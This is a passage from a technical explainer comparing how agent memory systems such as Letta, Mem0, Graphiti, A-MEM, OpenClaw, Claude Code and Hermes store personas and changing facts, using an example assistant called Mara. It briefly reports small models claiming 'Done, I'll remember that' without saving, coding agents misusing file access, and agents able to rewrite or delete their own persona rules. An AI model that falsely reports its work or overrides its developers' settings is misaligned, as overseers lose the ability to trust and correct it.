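The models without MemGPT had a large handicap, because they saw only a lossy summary of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search the full text. At 50 tokens each, the sixty messages come to about 3,000 tokens, which would have fitted in GPT-4's window and taken up a small fraction of GPT-4 Turbo's. Packer and colleagues didn't report how the models did when given the whole conversation. The models without MemGPT also had to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information, while MemGPT was to make its best guess. The test is good evidence that searching a complete record finds details that a summary leaves out, but it doesn't show that paging works better than reading everything.

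Packer and colleagues present this as a test of consistency, meaning that an agent's statements fit what both speakers have said before. They deliberately left out questions that the persona descriptions could answer, because an agent could have answered those without remembering the chats. An agent could therefore have a completely different personality in the sixth session and still answer every question correctly.

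### Opening a conversation

A second test did involve personas. MemGPT wrote the opening message of a new session, and Packer and colleagues measured how similar it was to the persona facts in the dataset. They reasoned that an engaging opener should draw on what the agent had learned in earlier sessions. MemGPT's openers scored 0.830 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.868 with GPT-4 and 0.857 with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 0.800 for openers written by people.

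MemGPT's openers were also longer than the human ones and covered more of the persona, which probably helped their scores. Someone who opens with one well-chosen question mentions fewer facts and may score lower on this measure.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that Mara stays in character. She could ask how Jonas likes Oslo, promise to be as blunt as ever and match the stored facts closely, then approve his forty-patient trial without comment. To stay in character, she has to act on her persona when nobody has mentioned it, and she has almost no chance to do that in an opening message.

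### Memory blocks

Letta has since divided the working context into labelled blocks. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* explains that each block has a label, a description of its purpose, a value (the text itself) and a size limit in characters. The usual pair is "persona" for the agent and "human" for the user. Letta's examples set the limit at 5,000 characters, or about 1,000 tokens at the 2023 paper's estimate of five characters per token. The harness puts every block into every prompt with its description, which is the model's main guide to what belongs in the block. The persona block's default description mentions maintaining "consistency and personality".

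The editing functions have changed as well. According to Letta's *Base tools*, memory_insert adds text at a chosen line, memory_replace swaps an exact phrase for another, and memory_rethink rewrites a whole block. A bad replacement might spoil one line of Mara's persona, but a bad rewrite could damage more of it, for example by dropping her rule about weak evidence while tidying up something else.

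Letta also summarises fewer messages than MemGPT did when the window fills up. By default it summarises about 30% of them and keeps the rest, according to Letta's *Compaction (summarization)*, and it summarises more only if what remains still doesn't fit. With the 144 messages from the example, it would summarise about 43 instead of 82. The summary usually comes from a smaller model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 for agents that run on Anthropic's models. The default mode leaves the agent's system prompt out of the request for a summary, though some optional modes include it. When the model summarises Mara's conversations, its input may therefore not show that weak evidence matters to her.

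### Background agents

MemGPT's model had to manage its memory while talking to the user. Letta later moved much of this work to a second agent that runs in the background. Letta's *Sleep-time agents* describes a version, which Letta labels experimental, in which the main agent has tools for searching its past conversations and archival memory, and the background agent has the tools for editing the main agent's memory blocks. The background agent runs after every five steps by default, reads the new messages and writes what it considers the most important lessons into the blocks.

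Running a memory-editing agent on a schedule doesn't guarantee useful edits. *Ezra Status Report, November 20th 2025* (2025), a forum post in the voice of Letta's support agent, describes a background agent that ran on time but immediately called the function that ends an editing session. When its developers removed that function, the agent produced some reasoning and stopped, still without editing anything. Requiring it to insert something into memory worked better, but the edits still had little substance.

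The wording of a background agent's own instructions can affect how much it changes memory. In a forum thread, *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, one suggestion was to tell the background agent that it must update memory, where the default text said only that it could. If Mara's developers made that change, her persona might be edited more often, even though they hadn't edited it themselves.

Letta now calls this process dreaming. According to Letta's *Memory*, dreaming can be set to start after a given number of steps or when the harness compacts the conversation, or it can be left off. When it is due, the harness either reminds the main agent to update its memory or launches a background agent to do so. A reminder at compaction resembles MemGPT's original warning. Anthropic offers a similar service for its own agents. Developers can let it update memory automatically or review the changes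 before they take effect, according to *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

### Memory under version control

In February 2026, Letta replaced the blocks in its coding agent, Letta Code, with a folder of text files. Letta's *Context Repositories* explains that Git tracks changes to these files and that the agent can edit them with ordinary file commands. Letta's *Our next phase* announced the removal of older functions such as core_memory_replace, on the grounds that current agents can do more with general computer tools. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) had already reported that an agent that kept conversations in files scored 74.0% on LoCoMo, a recall benchmark.

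The file system, MemFS, still separates text that is always in the prompt from text the agent has to look up. Letta's *MemFS* describes the current layout, in which files at the top level of the memory folder, such as persona.md, go into the system prompt on every turn. Folders with their own index files stay out of context until the agent opens them, and file and folder names help it find what it needs. Older agents keep the always-loaded text in a folder called "system". MemFS has no embedding index by default, so the agent searches its files by name and keyword.

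Git keeps a version of the files for each saved edit. If Mara changed her rule about weak evidence in May, her developers could find the edit and restore the old wording. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* adds that the agent's memory is backed up before any large reorganisation.

Letta still supports blocks in an older developer toolkit but recommends the file-based one for new agents. The software changes every few days, and some updates fix faults that directly concern behaviour. Letta's *Changelog* records one fault that sent corrections to an agent's behaviour to the company as product feedback instead of making them edits to the agent's memory.

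### What the agent can change about its persona

| Where the persona is | What the agent can change |
|---|---|
| MemGPT's system instructions | Nothing |
| MemGPT's working context | Any of it, through function calls |
| Letta block with default settings | Any of it, up to the size limit |
| Letta block set to read-only | Nothing |
| Writable block shared by several agents | Any of it, for every agent that uses the block |
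| Letta block with a sleep-time agent | Nothing through the main agent's default tools, but the background agent can rewrite it |
| MemFS file with default settings | Any of it, including whether the file is in the prompt |
| MemFS file marked read-only | Nothing, including the read-only mark |

By default, both blocks and files let Mara weaken or delete her rule about weak evidence. Packer and colleagues wanted agents to revise their working context as their understanding of their responsibilities changed, but whether that is wise for a persona is a separate question. A developer who wants to protect the rule from Mara's edits has to make it read-only.

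If Jonas's laboratory runs three assistants on one shared persona block, an edit by any of them changes all three at once. Letta's *Shared memory* recommends read-only blocks for policies and other text that should stay constant, and the memory tools can't modify these blocks. By contrast, the harness lists shared files in each agent's prompt but doesn't load their contents, so a persona kept only in a shared folder would have no effect until an agent opened the file.

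An edit can also be lost when two writers save the same block at about the same time. A developer's update through Letta's programming interface replaces the block's whole value, and the later save overwrites the earlier one. If the laboratory revised Mara's persona so that she raises doubts with Jonas privately first, a background agent rewriting the same block at that moment could erase the revision without anyone noticing. Git would report a conflict instead. But Letta's *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, a set of instructions for the agent, explains how the agent can resolve such conflicts itself, so Mara might end up choosing between her developers' wording and her own.

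The same instructions define the limits of her access. Only the user or the server can mark a file as read-only, and a check before each save rejects any attempt by the agent to change the mark or the file. If persona.md is not marked read-only, she can delete it, and the instructions use that file as their example of a deletion. She can also move it to a folder that the harness doesn't load. The full text and its history would then survive but have no effect on her replies.

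Even if the persona is read-only, other parts of the prompt can weaken its effect. Mara could still write in human.md that Jonas finds her objections tiresome, and the harness would load that note on every turn alongside the persona's instruction to speak up.

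## How do vector stores and knowledge graphs handle a fact that changes?

An agent built on MemGPT corrects an outdated fact by editing a line already in its prompt. Vector stores and knowledge graphs keep most facts outside the prompt, as separate items that the harness searches when a question comes in. When a fact changes, the old item stays in the store. Either the software finds and handles it, or the model that answers the question has to work out which version is current.

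As a test case, suppose Jonas told Mara on 3 March that he lived in Lisbon. He moved to Oslo on 14 June and first told her about the move on 2 July.

### Searching chunks of conversation

The simplest vector store holds the conversation itself. The harness cuts the text into chunks, such as single messages or passages of a few hundred words, and saves each chunk with its embedding. When Jonas asks something, the harness retrieves the k chunks closest to his question (nearest-neighbour search). Large stores add an index that finds most of the nearest chunks without comparing the question with every chunk. When Wu and colleagues varied k on LoCoMo, answers improved considerably up to k = 10 and very little after that.

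Chunking can separate words that depend on each other. If Jonas writes "I've taken the job in Oslo" and, a few messages later, "we moved there in June", the second message may land in a chunk that doesn't name the city.

Even with perfect chunks, similarity can't tell an old address from a new one. Imagine an embedding of only three numbers, for how much a text concerns Jonas's home, Lisbon and Oslo. (Real embeddings have no such tidy labels.)

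"Where does Jonas live?" = (1, 0, 0)

"Jonas lives in Lisbon" = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

"Jonas lives in Oslo" = (0.8, 0, 0.6)

All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the dot product, which is 0.8 for both cities. Nothing in the calculation represents which address is current. In a real store, differences in wording would break the tie, and may well favour Lisbon, since "I live in Lisbon" is closer to the question than "the last boxes made it up the stairs in Oslo". Jonas also had more than three months to mention Lisbon, so if k is small, old chunks could fill all the results.

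If the harness prints a date beside each chunk, a capable model will usually use the most recent version of a fact, but only if the search returned both the old and new versions. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve memory systems and found that similarity search on its own was among the weakest approaches at separating outdated statements from their corrections.

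A trait that shows only across many conversations is even harder to retrieve, because no single chunk contains it. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), from Mem0, a company that makes memory software for agents, gives the example of a user who orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months. The store then has eight records of pad thai orders but no record that the user loves Thai food. In this case, a search about dinner would probably find several of the orders, and a good model could infer the preference from them.

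A search is less likely to retrieve Mara's own habits. Suppose that in a dozen conversations she first raised her doubts with Jonas as a question and objected outright only if he dismissed it. One conversation was about a sample size, another was about a missing control group, and most had nothing to do with trials. A question about the forty-patient trial matches the chunk about sample size, which isn't enough to show the habit on its own. The reflections in a memory stream are one remedy, because they record the habit in a form that a search can find. Mem0 plans to add matching of behavioural patterns but had not done so when it described the example.

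### Mem0's 2025 method

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores short facts instead of chunks and tries to keep them current. For each exchange in a conversation, a model reads the exchange, a running summary and the ten messages before it, then lists the facts worth keeping. The harness retrieves the ten stored facts most similar to each new one, and the model compares them with the new fact and picks one of four operations.

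| Operation | When the model should pick it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | The store has no equivalent fact | Jonas is learning Norwegian |
| UPDATE | The candidate adds detail to a stored fact | "Jonas lives in Lisbon" becomes "Jonas lives in Lisbon, near the river" |
| DELETE | The candidate contradicts a stored fact | Jonas has moved, so "Jonas lives in Lisbon" has to go |
| NOOP | The store needs no change | Jonas says again that he values bluntness |

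Similarity search is much better suited to finding the old fact when a new one arrives. It gave both cities the same score because they answer the same question, so when the Oslo fact arrives, it retrieves the Lisbon fact and shows it to the model. If the update works, later searches for Jonas's home return only Oslo.

The weakness is that overwrites and deletions can't be undone. If Jonas writes in October that he is "in Lisbon until Friday", the system could mistake the trip for a move and delete Oslo. Even a correct deletion can remove information he needs later. When he asks whether the clinic near his old flat is still recruiting patients, the extracted facts may not show where that flat was. Mem0 later acknowledged both problems, reporting that overwriting had sometimes erased key information and that deletion had sometimes removed facts that mattered afterwards.

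Chhikara and colleagues also described a variant of Mem0 that used a separate graph database. When a new relation conflicted with an old one, this variant marked the old one as invalid but kept it. So in 2025, whether Mara could still find out that Jonas used to live in Lisbon depended on which version of Mem0 her developers had picked.

### What Mem0 does now

In April 2026, Mem0 stopped updating and deleting memories during its extraction step. A single model call now extracts facts and only adds them, which takes about half as long as before. The store keeps "Jonas lives in Lisbon" and adds "Jonas moved from Lisbon to Oslo in June." Mem0's open-source package works the same way. Developers can still delete a memory themselves or give it an expiry date.

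This removes the risk of a wrong deletion but leaves the search to separate current facts from outdated ones. Mem0 now ranks memories by embedding similarity, keywords and shared names. According to its migration guide, *Platform*, this ranking should put current information first. Mem0 also describes a "memory decay" setting that moves recently accessed memories up the ranking and idle ones down, without deleting or hiding anything. This may not help much with Jonas's address, because every search that returns both cities counts as a recent access for both.

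The answering model therefore often has to reconcile the two itself. The search results in the migration guide show when the store received each memory but have no separate field for when the fact was true. That date is recorded only if the extracting model wrote it into the sentence, as in "moved in June". On BEAM, a benchmark with conversations of up to ten million tokens, Mem0's worst category at the one-million-token size was resolving contradictions, where it scored 35.7. It scored 88.3 on following a user's preferences.

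Another change in the same release probably matters more for an agent's character. The old method often kept only the user's statements and ignored the agent's. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, Mem0's score on questions about the assistant's statements rose from 46.4 to 98.2. Under the old method, Mara could have objected to a trial in May and kept no memory of objecting, while a fact from Jonas's reply went into the store.

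The new method gives the agent's statements the same weight as the user's, so a mistaken remark by Mara about Jonas's diet can enter the store and count as much as his own words.

Mem0 still advertises graph memory, but it no longer uses a separate graph database. Instead, it picks out names, quotations and noun phrases from each memory, links the memories that share them, and uses the links to rank some memories higher. Search results no longer include relations, and the guide describes no labelled relation, such as LIVES_IN, that the software could mark as ended when Jonas moves.

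### Following relations through a graph

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph-based Agent Memory* that a vector store can be seen as a graph in which every memory connects to every other with a strength equal to their similarity. A knowledge graph has fewer connections, but each one has a meaning. Its nodes are entities, such as Jonas, Oslo or a particular trial, and its edges are relations between them. Each fact is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object.

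Named relations let the harness search in several steps, or hops. Suppose Mara's store holds these two facts among thousands:

forty-patient trial → RUN_BY → Bergen clinic

Ines → WORKS_AT → Bergen clinic

Jonas asks who could give an independent opinion of the trial. A similarity search should find the fact that the Bergen clinic ran it, but could easily miss "Ines works at the Bergen clinic", which has little in common with the question. Mara might then suggest Ines, who is a friend of Jonas and knows the field. A graph search starts at the trial and follows one link to the clinic and another to Ines, which gives the model the facts that show her conflict of interest.

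Following every edge soon returns too much, so graph systems need a way to rank what they reach. Sheverev and colleagues describe HippoRAG, which uses a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking search results. It assigns a score to the entities in the question and spreads that score along the edges, so entities with many short paths from the starting points score highest. The first version of HippoRAG did worse on simple, single-fact questions because spreading the score made the obvious answer stand out less. A second version corrected this by giving more weight to the passages the facts came from.

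### How Graphiti closes the Lisbon edge

Graphiti is an open-source graph engine made by Zep, a company that sells memory services for agents. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph with three layers. The bottom layer holds episodes, which for a conversation are the original messages. The middle layer holds entities and the facts that connect them. The top layer groups closely connected entities into communities, each with a summary.

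Suppose Jonas writes on 2 July, "I moved to Oslo on 14 June." Graphiti processes the message in six steps:

1. It saves the message unchanged as an episode, with the time Jonas sent it.
2. A model reads the message and the four before it and lists the entities. The speaker always counts as one, so the list is Jonas and Oslo. The model then checks its list for omissions and inventions.
3. Graphiti searches the graph for similar entities, and the model decides whether this Jonas is one it already contains.
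4. The model extracts facts. Each has a short label, such as LIVES_IN, and a fuller sentence.
5. The model works out when each fact began or ended, using the time of the message to interpret phrases such as "two weeks ago".
6. The model compares the new fact with related edges in the graph. It finds that Jonas can't have lived in both cities after 14 June, and Graphiti closes the Lisbon edge on that date.

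The Lisbon edge stays in the graph. Each edge has two pairs of times, one for when the fact held in the world and the other for when the graph recorded it:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Recorded as ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas lives in Lisbon | 3 March | 14 June | 3 March | 2 July |
| Jonas lives in Oslo | 14 June | | 2 July | |

To find what was true on a date t, the harness looks for edges with

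true from ≤ t < true until

where an empty end date counts as the indefinite future. For 20 June, this gives Oslo. But the graph contained no Oslo edge until 2 July, so anyone who had searched it on 20 June would have found Lisbon. If Mara posted a document to the Lisbon address that day, the first pair of dates makes it look like carelessness. The recording dates show that she used the only address she had.

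The accuracy of these dates depends on how well the model reads the conversation. In the prompt that Rasmussen and colleagues published, a fact stated in the present tense starts on the date of the message. Jonas said on 3 March that he lives in Lisbon, so his edge starts that day, even though he may have lived there for ten years. Sheverev and colleagues illustrate the value of such dates with the question of where a user lived in February, but for Jonas a strict search by date would find nothing.

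Graphiti also favours newly received information when facts conflict, which is sensible for conversation but riskier for documents. If Jonas uploads an old CV in October, the Lisbon address on it could displace his Oslo address unless the model detects that the CV is old.

When Mara needs the address, Graphiti searches by embedding, by keyword and by following links from relevant nodes. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time during this search, so it can still return both cities. Unlike with a plain vector store, though, the harness gives the model each fact with its dates, and "Lisbon, 3 March to 14 June" is hard to misread. Zep now says that outdated facts drop out of the graph's current state and that developers can query the graph for a particular point in time.

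Outdated facts still get into answers. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) tested a Graphiti-based system with 75 questions about preferences that users had since replaced, and the baseline version gave the outdated answer to 27% of them. It did the same for 43% of 44 questions about facts with several successive versions. A version with extra rules for managing different kinds of memory reduced these rates to 13% and 20%.

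Communities can also become outdated. When a new entity enters the graph, Graphiti adds it to the community that most of its neighbours belong to and revises that community's summary. The communities gradually diverge from those a fresh calculation would produce, so Rasmussen and colleagues recommend recalculating them periodically. Until then, a summary that describes Jonas's circle as researchers in Lisbon could outlast the edge it was based on.

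### Linked notes in A-MEM

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, propose something between a vector store and a knowledge graph. They took the idea from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping short notes and linking them to one another. Each note has seven parts:

m = {c, t, K, G, X, e, L}

Here c is the original text and t its time. A model writes keywords K, tags G and a description of the context X. The embedding e covers all the text in the note, and L is the set of links to other notes. To create the links, the harness finds the notes with the most similar embeddings, and the model decides which of them belong together. A link has no label or dates, so it can connect Jonas's Lisbon note to his Oslo note but does not record that one replaced the other. Zhou and colleagues class A-MEM as a hybrid, while Wu and colleagues class it as a flat vector store.

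A-MEM handles the move through what Xu and colleagues call memory evolution, in which the model may rewrite the keywords, tags and context of neighbouring notes after adding a new one. When the Oslo note arrives, the context of the Lisbon note might change from "where Jonas lives" to "where Jonas lived before Oslo". The Lisbon note's original text stays the same. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes the links and the revisions in a single model call, so one misjudgement could affect both.

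This works well for an address but is riskier for an agent's history. Suppose a note records that Mara objected to a trial with no control group, and its context reads "Mara catches a serious flaw". Weeks later, a second note records Jonas's complaint that she slows him down. A model linking the two notes could change the first note's context to "an example of Mara's excessive caution". The revised note replaces the previous version, so her words would survive but the earlier interpretation would be lost. When she next read the note, she would take her good judgement for a fault. Xu and colleagues tested only question answering, so there is no evidence of how often this happens.

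### Weighing the case for graphs

The best evidence for graphs comes from questions about facts that change. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, Zep gave the correct text for 44.4% of questions about updated facts, compared with 20.0% for plain embedding search and 15.6% for Mem0. They describe Mem0 as still updating and deleting facts, so its score is weak evidence about the current version. But the score does suggest that letting a model delete facts as it goes can be worse than leaving them alone.

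Graphs don't help with every kind of question. Wu and colleagues built a memory system around a tree of summaries, then replaced the tree with a graph built the way Zep builds its own. Scores on questions about time rose very slightly, but the overall score fell. Graphs are also slow to build. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 155 seconds per query for Zep, including the time spent building the memory, and 36 seconds for Mem0.

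A more serious objection is that extraction mistakes become part of the graph's structure. Sheverev and colleagues write that many errors in graph memories now come from identifying entities, and fewer from search. Suppose Jonas, Mara's user, has a vegetarian colleague who is also called Jonas. If the model decides at step 3 that they are the same person, the graph gives Mara's user his colleague's diet, employer and friends. Searches then follow those edges, and the model uses them when it rewrites the summary of Jonas. In a vector store, "Jonas is vegetarian" would also be wrong, but the error would be limited to that sentence.

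Graphiti links every fact to the episodes it came from, so a person could trace a mistake, though Zep's *Context Graph overview* warns that provenance does not guarantee correctness. Some information may never enter the graph. Zep's *Graphiti* advises developers to use models that reliably produce structured output, because others, especially small ones, can cause ingestion to fail.

The main difficulty for an agent's character is that manner doesn't divide easily into entities and relations. The published prompts require each relation to connect two distinct entities and forbid creating entities for actions. "Jonas PREFERS bluntness" fits, provided the model treats bluntness as a concept. Mara's rule might become "Mara SPEAKS_UP_ABOUT weak evidence", which omits that she should do so even when nobody has asked. The fuller sentence that Graphiti stores on each edge can preserve such conditions,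 so the difficulty is greater for habits that nobody has put into words, such as Mara's way of first raising a doubt as a question.

Graphiti still has those habits on record, because it keeps the original messages. The trouble is what reaches the model. In Rasmussen and colleagues' experiments, the context consisted of facts with their dates and summaries of entities, with no original dialogue. On LongMemEval this averaged 1,600 tokens from histories of about 115,000:

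1,600 / 115,000 ≈ 1.4%

Such heavy compression explains why answers came about ten times faster than when the model read everything. It also removes nearly all the examples a model could use to learn how Mara talks. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the raw dialogue alongside the triples to avoid this kind of loss, but a developer also has to put some of that dialogue in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues list "sentiment memory" among the types of agent memory, a log of the user's feedback or frustration that an agent can use to adjust its style. This log would help Mara notice that Jonas is annoyed, but it wouldn't include how she usually responds to him when he is.

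A graph can also give trivial and important facts the same status. *Fortunate Recall* notes that in Zep a scheduling detail and an identity trait are the same kind of edge. The paper's baseline system failed about a third of 94 questions about stable identity. Dates on edges can't fix those failures, since the facts hadn't changed.

### What each design keeps of Mara

Suppose that in May, Mara told Jonas that a trial he liked had no control group, and he reluctantly cut it from his draft. The system prompt contains her persona, including the rule that led her to object. The extraction steps described here process conversation, so the persona enters the store only if someone uploads it or Mara talks about it.

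| Design | Facts: Jonas's home | Experience: the objection in May | Persona: the rule about weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks in a vector store | Both cities, in Jonas's words | The full exchange, if a search finds it | Complete if somebody uploads it, but only some questions will retrieve it |
| Mem0 in 2025 | Oslo | Perhaps only that Jonas cut the trial | Usually nothing |
| Mem0 since April 2026 | Both cities | A sentence or two about what Mara said | Whatever she happens to say about herself |
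| Graphiti | Both cities, with dates | The full exchange in the store, but usually only a fact about it in the prompt | A summary of Mara based on her conversations |
| A-MEM | Both cities, with descriptions that can change | The full exchange, with a description that later notes can change | As for chunks, with added keywords and links |

All of these systems handle facts about the user better than the agent's own past. Zep shows the same imbalance as the older Mem0. With GPT-4o, Zep correctly answered 80.4% of LongMemEval's questions about what the assistant had said, compared with 94.6% when the model read the whole history. On questions about the user's preferences, Zep scored 56.7%, compared with 20.0% for the whole history. These results are from early 2025, and both companies have changed their software since.

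These stores handle the persona worst, so an agent that uses them still needs its persona in the system prompt. Graphiti makes every speaker an entity and gives every entity a summary, so Mara would have a node with a description that a model wrote from things she had said. If she accepted weak evidence for a month, the summary might well describe an easy-going assistant, and the harness could retrieve it into the same prompt as her persona.

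## What happens when an agent keeps its memory in plain files?

A folder of text files can hold an agent's persona along with everything else it remembers, whereas with vector stores and knowledge graphs the persona stays in the system prompt. Mara's makers can write "say so when evidence is weak" in one file, and Mara can note in another that Jonas has moved to Oslo.

Working agents increasingly keep their long-term memory in plain files, according to *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026). The files are usually Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. When a session starts, the harness loads a few of them into the context window. The rest stay on disk, where the agent can list, search and open them. The agent saves and corrects memories with ordinary file tools, as Letta's agents do in MemFS.

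One advantage of plain files is that the model needs no new skill to use them. *memory for coding agents* argues that coding agents have had the most training in searching a directory and reading the relevant file. It also describes a program that shows an agent its past sessions as a folder with one file per session. The program generates each file only when the agent reads it, so the underlying data can be stored in another form.

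### Mara's three files

OpenClaw has a file specifically for character. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists SOUL.md for persona, tone and boundaries, USER.md for the user's stable preferences and current projects, and a daily log named after the date. A short version of Mara's folder might look like this:

```
SOUL.md
You are Mara, a research assistant. Be plain and brief.
Say so when evidence is weak, even if nobody has asked.

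USER.md
Jonas lives in Oslo. Be blunt about his drafts.
Choose vegetarian restaurants for him.

memory/2026-09-14.md
Jonas is writing a grant proposal. The funder rejects
claims based on fewer than 100 patients.
```

The harness loads SOUL.md and USER.md in every session, so whatever Jonas asks, Mara has her rule, his wish for bluntness, and the mistake about his diet. OpenClaw recommends keeping only current directives in USER.md, without dates, and the history in the daily notes, so nothing next to the restaurant line shows when or why she wrote it.

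Mara is less certain to see the daily note, because she normally has to search for it. But OpenClaw's harness can add recent notes to the first turn after the user types /new or /reset. OpenClaw's default instructions also tell the agent to read the notes for today and yesterday when a session starts. If Mara follows them, she has the funder's minimum in context on 14 and 15 September. If Jonas opens a new session on the 16th and asks whether forty patients are enough, she has to search for it.

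One version of these instructions, in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* template, tells the agent to rely on what the harness has already loaded and to reread the startup files only if something is missing. This saves a few calls, but Mara might not realise a note is missing if she has forgotten it exists.

Mara could copy the funder's minimum into MEMORY.md, the file for lasting facts and decisions. OpenClaw's guidance is to load that file only in the agent's main private session, to keep its contents out of group chats. She would then have her persona and Jonas's preferences in the laboratory's shared channel, but not the minimum. As a result, she could miss the strongest objection to his claim while still sounding like herself.

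OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends short rules that change how the agent behaves. By this standard, "call out bad ideas early" is a good rule and "maintain professionalism at all times" is a bad one. Life stories and records of past changes don't belong in the file, and operating rules go in AGENTS.md, which the harness also loads every session. This is a maker's advice, not a tested result, but it fits Mara's case. "Mara values rigour" would be an accurate description, but "say so when evidence is weak, even if nobody has asked" specifies what the model should do when Jonas shows it a small trial.

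### Where other harnesses put the same text

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that people using Claude Code write instructions in CLAUDE.md, while Claude keeps its own notes in a folder called auto memory. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, approaches they have confirmed, ongoing projects, and where to find outside information. Each note has its own file and a one-line entry in an index called MEMORY.md.

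The harness loads CLAUDE.md in full, up to 4 mebibytes, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first. Claude opens the individual notes when it needs them, so the wording of an index line can matter more than the note behind it. Mara can act on "Jonas wants blunt criticism" without opening the note, but she would have to open it if the line were only "Jonas: working preferences".

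A persona in CLAUDE.md also has a weaker position than one in SOUL.md. OpenClaw puts SOUL.md in the system prompt, but Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow the file strictly, especially if its instructions are vague or conflicting. Developers can add text to the system prompt instead, but they must supply it at every launch.

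Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a more basic arrangement for developers who build their own agents. Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete files under a directory called /memories. The developer's application carries out each operation and determines where the data is actually stored. Anthropic's servers don't load any of the files automatically, but they add an instruction, in capitals, telling Claude to view the directory before doing anything else.

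That first view lists file names and sizes, two levels deep, and Claude chooses what to open. If Mara's persona were in one of these files, she might not open it when asked about a grant, so her developers should put the persona in the system prompt. Anthropic also suggests periodically deleting files that haven't been opened for a long time. This suits old progress logs, but it could remove an instruction that Mara needs only twice a year.

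Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, keeps much less text in the prompt. The company's *Persistent Memory* gives default limits of 2,200 characters for MEMORY.md, which holds the agent's notes, and 1,375 for USER.md, or about 1,300 tokens in total. The harness puts both files in the system prompt and keeps every past conversation in a database that the agent can search. The persona has its own file, SOUL.md, so it doesn't take up space meant for the notes.

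| Harness | Mara's persona | Jonas's preferences | The note of 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Every session, in the system prompt | Every session, up to 4,000 characters | For a day or two, then only if she searches |
| Claude Code | Every session, as a user message, if it is in CLAUDE.md | An index line every session, the details when she opens the file | An index line every session, the details when she opens the file |
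| Anthropic's memory tool | When she opens the file, unless a developer adds it to the system prompt | When she opens the file | When she opens the file |
| Hermes Agent | In a separate SOUL.md | Every session, up to 1,375 characters | Every session if she saved it in MEMORY.md, otherwise when she searches past conversations |

### When a file is full

Every file that loads automatically takes up room in the context window, so the harnesses limit its size. They differ in what happens when the agent exceeds the limit.

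Hermes Agent refuses the new entry. In Nous Research's example, the notes already take up 2,100 of 2,200 characters, and the agent tries to add an entry of 250. The harness reports how much it has to cut, apparently counting three characters for the separator between entries:

2,100 + 250 + 3 − 2,200 = 153

The agent must then shorten or remove at least 153 characters of older notes in the same operation that adds the new one. Once the file is full, Mara has to decide what to forget whenever she adds a note, but the limit at least makes her decide openly, with all the entries in front of her.

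When an addition makes the index too long, Claude Code saves it but returns an error with an instruction to shorten the index, because the harness will drop everything past the limit at the next session. OpenClaw leaves a marker where it cuts an overlong file. Its default limit is 12,000 characters in some versions, but in April 2026 its documentation listed 20,000 per file and 150,000 in total. A two-line persona fits within any of these limits, but a MEMORY.md that has grown for a year may be too long.

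Even a file within its limit can differ from what the model receives. Claude Code removes certain comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, so that people can leave notes without using up context. If someone put Mara's rule inside such a comment by mistake, the rule would look normal in a text editor, but she wouldn't receive it at startup.

### When an edit takes effect

Hermes Agent copies its two memory files into the system prompt when a session starts and doesn't update that copy until the next session. This lets the model's provider reuse its earlier processing of the unchanged text, which makes each call cheaper. It also means that Mara can't change her current instructions by writing to those files during a session.

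The drawback is that corrections take effect late. Suppose Jonas tells Mara on Monday to stop booking vegetarian restaurants. She corrects the file at once, but her system prompt still contains the old line. At first, she can still see his correction in the conversation. On messaging services such as Telegram, however, one session can last for weeks and survive restarts, and the harness compacts it repeatedly. If the summary omits Jonas's correction, only the outdated line remains in Mara's context. Nous Research recommends starting a new session whenever a task ends or the topic changes.

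After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts the current text back into the conversation. Compaction can still lose instructions that the user gave only in conversation.

An agent can also say it has saved something when it hasn't. Hermes Agent saves a memory only if the model calls the memory tool, and Nous Research reports that small models often reply "Done, I'll remember that" without calling it. Plain files make this easy to check, since Jonas can open USER.md and look for the entry.

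Careless edits are another risk. Hermes Agent once had a "replace" operation that overwrote a whole entry. Models used it as if it swapped only a phrase, and erased the other facts in the entry. Updating Jonas's address in an entry such as "Jonas lives in Lisbon and wants blunt criticism" could have removed the instruction that governs how Mara talks to him. Nous Research has since replaced the operation with one that changes only the words the model specifies, but Nous Research still recommends packing several related facts into each entry to save space.

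General file tools can do wider damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, with results including corrupted, lost and leaked data. The reports cover only misuse, so they don't show how often it happens. Zhong and colleagues propose file systems that show what an agent's action changed and can undo it. Git provides some of this for memory folders, and if Git is installed, OpenClaw sets it up automatically for new ones.

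### SoMem builds a graph from files

A developer can keep an agent's memory in text files and still get the links and dates of a knowledge graph. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) present SoMem, which keeps memory in Markdown documents and builds a graph and a timeline from them.

SoMem has three kinds of document. Source records contain the original conversations, and the agent can't change them. Topic documents are the agent's organised notes, which it can rewrite, split and regroup. Core is one small document of long-term preferences, standing requirements and background that the agent often needs. The agent chooses what to promote from the topic documents into Core, and the harness loads Core for every question.

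When new conversations x arrive at update t, the memory changes in two steps:

S_t = Append(S_{t−1}, x_t)

(T_t, C_t) = Organize(S_t, T_{t−1}, C_{t−1})

In the first step, code adds the conversations to the Source records S. In the second, the model revises the Topic documents T and the Core C.

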